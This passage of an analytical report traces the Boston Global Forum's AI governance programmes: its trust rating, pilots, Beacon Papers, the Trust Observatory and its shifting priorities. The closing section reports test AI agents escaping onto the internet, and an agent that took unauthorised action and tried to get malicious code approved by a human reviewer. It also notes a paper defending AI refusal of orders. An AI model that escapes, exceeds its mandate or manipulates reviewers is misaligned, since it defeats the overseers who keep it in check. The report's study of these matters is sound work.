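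BGF and MDI also create boards quickly. In December 2025, MDI announced a separate standards board for digital assets, with its own quality index and a "Global Ledger of Esteemed Digital Assets". BGF planned to launch an "AIWS Trust Order Board" in Tokyo in June 2026. How these bodies relate to the seventeen-member board is unclear.

### Pilots, a charter and a telecoms company

BGF had already launched the rating on February 21, three weeks before the white paper. In the announcement, Boston Global Forum (2026) described three groups of criteria and grades from A to F, and promised pilots and a first index "in the coming months". The white paper replaced the grades with tiers and postponed the national scores until 2028.

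BGF planned four pilots for 2026: a medical system in Japan or South Korea, a public service in Vietnam, a technology platform and a financial institution. It was to sign agreements with all four by the end of March and publish a report on the method by December. AIWS has mentioned a version 1.2 of the standards. BGF's newsletters from mid-2026 and the autumn promote the architecture but give no score for any system, institution or country. As of early December 2026, BGF does not appear to have published a rating, though its report on the method is not yet late.

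The plan for these pilots has real merits, since BGF set the criteria for success in advance and promised to publish outside reviewers' findings even if they are critical. But some of the criteria need work. One is a correlation of at least 0.80 between assessors' marks, but if one assessor always marked two points higher than another, their marks would correlate perfectly and still put systems in different tiers. Another is a "significant positive correlation" between a system's hallucination rate and its score for truthfulness. BGF presumably meant a negative correlation, because as written, systems that make more things up should score higher.

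The independence of the reviewers is also doubtful. BGF's candidates for the technical review include the MIT Media Lab, at the same university as Pentland, and its candidates for civil-society observer include the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which began at MDI. For the national pilots, BGF published expected scores two years ahead, 65 to 78 for Japan and 45 to 60 for Vietnam. It intends to settle the final scores with the two governments, which will make it hard to persuade others to trust the index.

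BGF went ahead with the Trusted Order without the pilots, although it had warned that skipping a phase would undermine the credibility of the later ones. It had scheduled the declaration of founding partners for May 2029, but it prepared *The Tokyo Compact* (2026), a "Founding Constitutional Charter" of the Trust Order, for adoption on June 12, 2026.

VNPT, Vietnam's state-owned telecoms group, has shown the most concrete interest so far. Its chief executive, Huynh Quang Liem, spoke at a BGF roundtable at Harvard Business School on May 13, 2026, and BGF reported that he affirmed a commitment to building Trust Infrastructure with it. He listed six areas of work: the dashboard, the rating, the index, an "AI Trust Lab" in Vietnam, software for public trust, and training. Tuan proposed the same six in his own remarks.

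BGF says the work is "expected to begin" inside VNPT and spread from there. In its report, BGF mentions no signed contract, budget or start date, and names no AI system that VNPT will submit for rating. So the commitment is best read as a statement of intent. It could still become important, because VNPT runs data centres and Vietnamese language models that BGF could assess.

Whether the white paper's proposals are carried out may depend on funding. A rating takes sixteen weeks and involves an accredited laboratory, an outside auditor and an expert panel. The emergency protocol requires a duty officer who can start monitoring a suspected incident within an hour. The white paper has no budget for any of this, and MDI, which has a small income, had no employees in 2024.

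### The Beacon Papers

BGF's newer ideas appear in the Beacon Papers, and its articles usually reduce each paper to a maxim. No. 8 defends "Constructive AI Dissent", the idea that an AI system should be able to refuse an order. No. 9 calls for AI chips with built-in safeguards. No. 10 would require a human to answer for any consequential action an AI agent takes, and No. 11 would require a mandate for any power. According to No. 15, better AI output does not by itself show that humanity has advanced, and No. 16 calls for humans to understand what AI discovers.

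No. 5, *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026), makes an argument as well as stating maxims. It begins with AI agents that left their test environments in July and reached other organisations' systems. The usual answer is to put a human in charge. Nguyen argues that this is necessary but not enough, because the human may only be clicking "approve" on requests that nobody has time to read, and because a dictatorship can keep perfect human command over its AI while using it to censor and spy on the population.

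He therefore sets two conditions for legitimate command. A machine may act only under a limited mandate that an identifiable person can revoke at once, and that person's authority must come from the people it governs, who must be able to challenge it and take it back. He recognizes that controlling the machines requires logs, constant monitoring and an off switch, all of which a tyrant would also want. He proposes keeping these tools open to independent checks and never placing them under a single authority's control. The principle is reasonable, but he doesn't explain who would enforce it against an unwilling government.

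The essay also conflicts with BGF's own plans. Nguyen writes that following the law is no defence, because "every sophisticated autocracy acts under law". Vietnam, one of BGF's two chosen founding national partners, is a one-party state whose citizens cannot vote the ruling party out. It would fail the second condition of the essay's test, but BGF expects it to qualify at least as an observer on the white paper's index.

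### The Trust Observatory

On September 27, 2026, BGF announced the AIWS Trust Observatory, a civil-society body with no legal powers that would watch powerful AI companies and governments and issue warnings at four levels. According to AIWS, it will gather evidence at five "stations": how AI systems behave, what footprint they have, what consequences follow, who has access, and what insiders report. A Commitment Register will compare companies' and governments' public promises on AI safety with their actions, and a Blind Spot Map will list what outsiders can't see and which disclosure rules would help.

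The register is the most promising part because it needs patience more than money and any reader could check its entries. The rules on evidence are also good. Every finding gets a grade, no public conclusion may rest on confidential sources alone, and the subjects have a right of reply. BGF also bars anyone under observation from funding the observatory, but the ban does not appear to cover honours such as BGF's award to Anthropic's chief executive.

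*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, had proposed a similar observatory as a step that the world could agree on before attempting stricter regulation. BGF's version does not need such agreement, so it can start sooner, but it will have to rely on volunteers and on whatever companies choose to disclose. Its first quarterly report is due at the end of January 2027.

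### Use and criticism outside BGF

The clearest outside interest comes from the Global Association of Risk Professionals. It published the 2025 feature in which Weldon introduced readers to the Social Contract and a BGF accord on AI in finance, and a year later it published Nguyen's essay on command. Both pieces gave BGF a professional audience beyond its mailing list, but publishing them does not mean the association uses any proposed rating. MIT's online archive holds the seven-layer report in the collection of a laboratory that researches cyberpolitics, the speciality of Choucri, one of the report's authors.

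No regulator, company or researcher outside BGF's circle is known to have applied the Trust Rating or examined it in print, though a thorough search might find an example. Critics would have little to evaluate until BGF publishes a score.

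## How have the priorities changed since the mid-2010s?

The Boston Global Forum has changed its main theme every year or two since 2015, often soon after an event in the news. It rarely announces that a theme is over. In 2026 its website menu still lists a cybersecurity day, a virtual city and an "Age of Global Enlightenment", although it now writes little about them.

### From cybersecurity to AI

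One early priority of the Boston Global Forum (BGF) was the safety of factory workers, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. By late 2015, BGF had turned to cybersecurity. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, sent that December's forum a message on the subject, which BGF reprinted in *Backcover of “Remaking the World”*. BGF chose "Build G7 Cyber-Security Norms" as its issue of the year for 2016. For 2017 it chose "Prevent Cyberwarfare", warning that states could attack power, water and financial networks.

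AI became BGF's main priority between 2017 and 2019. The fullest chronology comes from a speech that BGF's chief executive gave to a civil-society meeting in India. Nguyen (2023), in *The C20 Technology and Security for One World Summit*, dated the ideas of "AI-Government" and "AI-Citizen" to 2019, after AIWS itself and the seven-layer model. That date may be a year late, since Vietnam's national television named him person of the year for 2018 for his work on AI-Government, according to a conference biography.

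### An accord and an "Age of Global Enlightenment"

In 2020 and 2021 BGF shifted its focus from how governments should use AI to what countries should promise each other. After the Social Contract of 2020, it proposed an AI International Accord, which would commit countries to constructive uses of AI and prohibit destructive ones. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *In Advance of International Parley, New Book Pushes for Global Accords* (2021) announced that former presidents and prime ministers would meet online from September 7 to 9 to discuss the future of digital technology. Tuan said in his 2023 chronology that BGF had announced the accord, but he named no government that had joined it.

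Michael Dukakis Institute's *Remaking the World* (2021), published on July 1, the day the book on the next theme was released, explained that the accord was one of the book's key proposals. BGF produced the book with United Nations Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities, and promoted it heavily. Seven of the nine publications from 2021 and 2022 listed on BGF's Wilson Center site are about the book.

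The "Age of Global Enlightenment" in its title means a more humane, peaceful and secure world, built largely with AI, blockchain and other digital technology. The phrase is broad enough to fit almost any event. In December 2021 BGF used it for a meeting on turning Nha Trang, on the coast of Vietnam, into an innovation centre. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Building Nha Trang-Khanh Hoa in becoming an innovation center* (2021) advertised the meeting. BGF used the phrase again in April 2023 for a conference on Japan, AIWS's *The Shinzo Abe Initiative 2nd Conference* (2023).

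John Cabot University, an American university in Rome, also took up the theme. Its *JCU launches Tech and Peace Global Initiative with UN Centennial Program* (2022) describes a symposium held that October, "inspired and guided" by the book. BGF was a partner in the event, so the symposium is limited evidence of independent interest.

### War and the Four Pillars

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led BGF to focus on war and alliances again. That November, BGF's *Building US-European Alliance-Japan-India as the Pillars for World Peace and Security* (2022) proposed that the United States, Europe, Japan and India pool their resources against threats from Russia and China. On the first anniversary of the invasion, a group that BGF calls its Global Enlightenment Leaders urged Vladimir Putin to withdraw.

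The newsletter's Four Pillars column applied the idea to current events. On January 2, 2024, Minh Nguyen (2024) reviewed conflicts by region in *New Year Resolutions* and hoped that the Pillars would send Ukraine more weapons, because a war of attrition might go against it. She did not mention AI. In late August, Nguyen (2024) argued in *Incursion in Kursk and hidden wars elsewhere* that Ukraine's advance into Russia had made peace more likely by giving Moscow a reason to negotiate. She added that Russia is "not a normal rational actor", which weakens her argument. In another week that month, she only listed articles to read.

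The column may overstate how far BGF as a whole had shifted its attention to war. The columnist had just finished a degree in history and politics, according to Boston Global Forum's *Minh Nguyen*, and MDI's website was mostly publishing AI news at the time. But BGF's leaders shared the interest. Dukakis, Damodaran and colleagues wrote about the Four Pillars in *Shinzo Abe Initiative Report* (2024) for a conference in Tokyo in March. In December, Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2024) called the pillars a flagship programme and tied them to "AIWS – New Democracy", a plan to support democratic government with AI.

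### Government and finance around the clock

The main part of that plan was AIWS Government 24/7, which is outlined on the same page as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *OpenAI announces new o3 models* (2024). Civil servants would work in three shifts and chatbots would answer routine questions, so that public services never closed. A city could try this now. BGF also wanted AI to forecast problems and help governments adjust policies in real time. That proposal is harder to judge because BGF didn't explain who would decide when a forecast favored one policy and voters wanted another.

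BGF unveiled a logo and poster for the idea on December 12, 2024, and soon extended it to finance. BGF's list of 2025 events includes a March conference in Tokyo on AI and finance platforms and an April conference at Harvard on the Boston Finance Accord for AI Governance 24/7, a set of ethical standards for AI in finance. In June, BGF presented a model for a bank, reported in its *First Official Boston Plurality Summit Unveils AIWS Bank and Digital Assets Model* (2025).

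By that autumn, the theme had moved far from AI. In an item posted with the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Connecting Sacred Places and Spiritual Values in the AI World Society (AIWS)*, BGF said it was issuing digital tokens to celebrate winners of its peace award, including Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. The tokens don't seem to address any problem with AI.

Government 24/7 was still in use in January 2026. After the United States detained Nicolás Maduro, Boston Global Forum called for a presidential election in Venezuela within thirty days and proposed a pilot there, with a service portal and public dashboard. By the spring, trust had become the leading theme. The white paper on the Trust Architecture appeared in March, and Boston Global Forum said in its Beacon Declaration on May 1 that trust must guide the AI age alongside intelligence, power and innovation.

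### What has stayed the same

BGF has always looked to allied governments to act. It addressed the G7 in 2016 and the Four Pillars in 2024. In July 2026, the Michael Dukakis Institute published an article on the NATO summit in Ankara, where allies debated access to the most advanced American models. Japan has played a part in nearly every period. It hosted the 2016 G7 summit, it is home to the Shinzo Abe Initiative, and BGF launched the Trust Order there.

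Vietnam is an equally constant partner, which complicates BGF's opposition to authoritarian states. In Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Leadership Program August 2024* (2024), Tuan described the Indo-Pacific Spark Initiative as a possible network independent of "authoritarian actors like China and Russia". Vietnam, a one-party state, was to be a member. The Wilson Center, BGF's partner in the project, stressed opportunities for Vietnam to improve its economic and political relations with Japan, India, the EU and the United States.

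In October 2025 Tuan presented Government 24/7 to Vietnam's leader, Tô Lâm, in London. *Address to Tô Lâm, Vietnam's National Leader*, published by NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, told him that such a government would make his country a model for others. BGF therefore seems to choose its partners at least as much for their foreign policy as for how they govern.

Culture and spirituality are absent from the cybersecurity issues of 2016 and 2017. In 2023 Tuan invited artists into his "Global Enlightenment Community", and by 2025 the theme was prominent. The article on sacred places proposes a network of them, from Varanasi in India to Yellowstone, as the "spiritual backbone" of a future society. Another text uses a Japanese constitution from the year 604 as the model for seventeen articles on AI. Most of this has little to do with the decisions governments have to make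 about AI.

### How much attention goes to loss of control?

Until 2026, very little of BGF's work dealt with AI systems that escape human control. Tuan began his 2023 speech with the dangers of "uncontrolled and unregulated" AI, but he mostly meant a lack of rules. His clearest example of harm was a nationalist government deceiving its people through the media. He also asked how to control AI assistants, which the Social Contract treats as a centre of power. His answers were education, leadership training, alliances and a shared market, none of which would detect or stop a system that was already misbehaving.

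By then, BGF had encountered the larger worry about self-improving AI. Its notes on a February 2023 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber mention his suggestion that such AI could transform civilisation around 2040. The notes describe the outcome as uncertain but don't discuss it further.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that advised it on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could equal or surpass human intellect. *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024), from BGF's Michael Dukakis Institute, summarised the news in three short paragraphs and added three sentences of comment. The institute called on companies to uphold their responsibility to humanity, but it asked nothing specific of OpenAI and didn't discuss what the loss of the team might mean.

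That same autumn it reposted part of a much more substantive essay from TIME. *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously* (Colson, 2024) warned that AGI could become uncontrollable and called for government insight into the most powerful systems and mandatory security against theft. The only comment it added was that BGF had been "pioneering" AIWS since 2017.

A year later BGF took the danger more seriously but still proposed little that would reduce it. On October 5, 2025, it endorsed a warning by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that AI that can deceive and form its own goals could lead to human extinction. It promised to act through the Boston Finance Accord, Government 24/7 and a global alliance, but standards for banks and round-the-clock government services don't protect people from a deceptive AI. That month BGF also praised a new California law that addresses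 the danger more directly by requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

BGF's priorities did change in 2026. In June it published *When Intelligence Begins to Build Itself* (Nguyễn, 2026), a discussion paper on AI that helps to build its successors. Two assistants, identified only as Eleanor and Theodore, are credited with shaping the technical analysis. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of the same title, the paper also covers abilities that emerge only when many AI agents work together. It proposes a registry of advanced capabilities, continuous monitoring and a "Trusted Pause Protocol", on the principle that a system must slow down when its abilities exceed what anyone has verified.

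The most substantial article is the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Summer Of Rogue AI*, from August. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in ten of 122 runs of one cybersecurity test, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then tried to get a human reviewer to approve it.

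BGF handled this evidence well. It made clear that the systems were being tested with reduced safeguards, and that the incidents did not show AI acting against people in ordinary use. It then proposed a shared record of such incidents and a platform for monitoring, overriding and shutting down AI agents. It also asked how people can keep real authority over a system that can persuade them, and answered that they need a culture of reading what they approve. This is BGF's best case so far for treating culture as part of AI policy.

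The article is less convincing when BGF credits the detection of both incidents to "trust infrastructure", its own term for work that other organisations did. BGF also writes that much depended on a few institutions that "happened to be looking", but later says that none of it was luck.

In September, after Anthropic disclosed how much of its research Claude now leads, AIWS argued that an AI system may help design its successor but must not expand its own authority, hide material changes or decide that it no longer needs oversight. AIWS also asked for independent evaluation and a way to interrupt such systems.

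A rough count supports the impression that more of the MDI articles are now about the dangers of powerful AI or human control over it. These were the main subject of one of nine articles on a page from late 2024, two of nine on a page from autumn 2025, and five of ten on a page from autumn 2026. Three of the nine from late 2024 were about quantum computing. Even in 2026, BGF writes mostly about institutions and oversight. It has little on technical safety, such as how to train a model to have safe goals or how to find out what it is computing.

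BGF's coverage is still uneven, as its treatment of the Bridgetown summit on AI safety shows. When the meeting in Barbados ended on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that governments were too often "playing catch-up" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

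These are close to BGF's proposals of the summer and autumn, and Tuan attended the summit, but BGF does not appear to have published an article about it. It illustrated a piece on mathematical discovery with a photograph of Tuan and Mottley and a caption about debt and climate.

### Adaptation or replacement?

BGF keeps introducing new concepts, which could mean that it is adapting one programme to events or repeatedly replacing unfinished projects.

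The timing suggests that BGF adapted its priorities to events. It proposed the Pillars nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and announced a framework for governing AI assistants five months after ChatGPT appeared. The later ideas also build on earlier ones. Boston Global Forum's *Remaking the World* (2021) presents the Social Contract as part of the book's foundation, and the human control that BGF demands in 2026 goes back to the accountability in the 2018 model. Some continuity is unsurprising, since Tuan, Dukakis and Patterson have been involved throughout.

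The history of individual projects suggests the opposite. In October 2021 BGF described AIWS City as a virtual city for testing its values, which it admitted were untested. It later offered the city as a model for rebuilding Ukraine, but has reported no test results. In August 2024 Tuan sought partners for Boston Areti AI, an assistant to help leaders make ethical decisions. In January 2026 BGF promoted AIWS Angel, a kindly AI companion for everyone, without saying what had happened to Areti. That same month BGF was recommending Government 24/7 for Venezuela, but the list of the AIWS architecture in the August article on rogue AI does not include it.

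When BGF starts a new project, it usually explains only how the project expresses the same values as earlier ones. An organisation adapting a programme would normally also explain what it had learned from the previous project. So the ideas carry over, but most of the projects look replaced rather than adapted. Some work may have continued out of public view, and the agreement with VNPT could still help the Trust Architecture last longer than earlier projects, though the pace at which BGF starts new ones makes that harder. BGF started another project, AIWS Home, on August 14, 2026, and planned to open it on September 23, four days before it announced the Trust Observatory.
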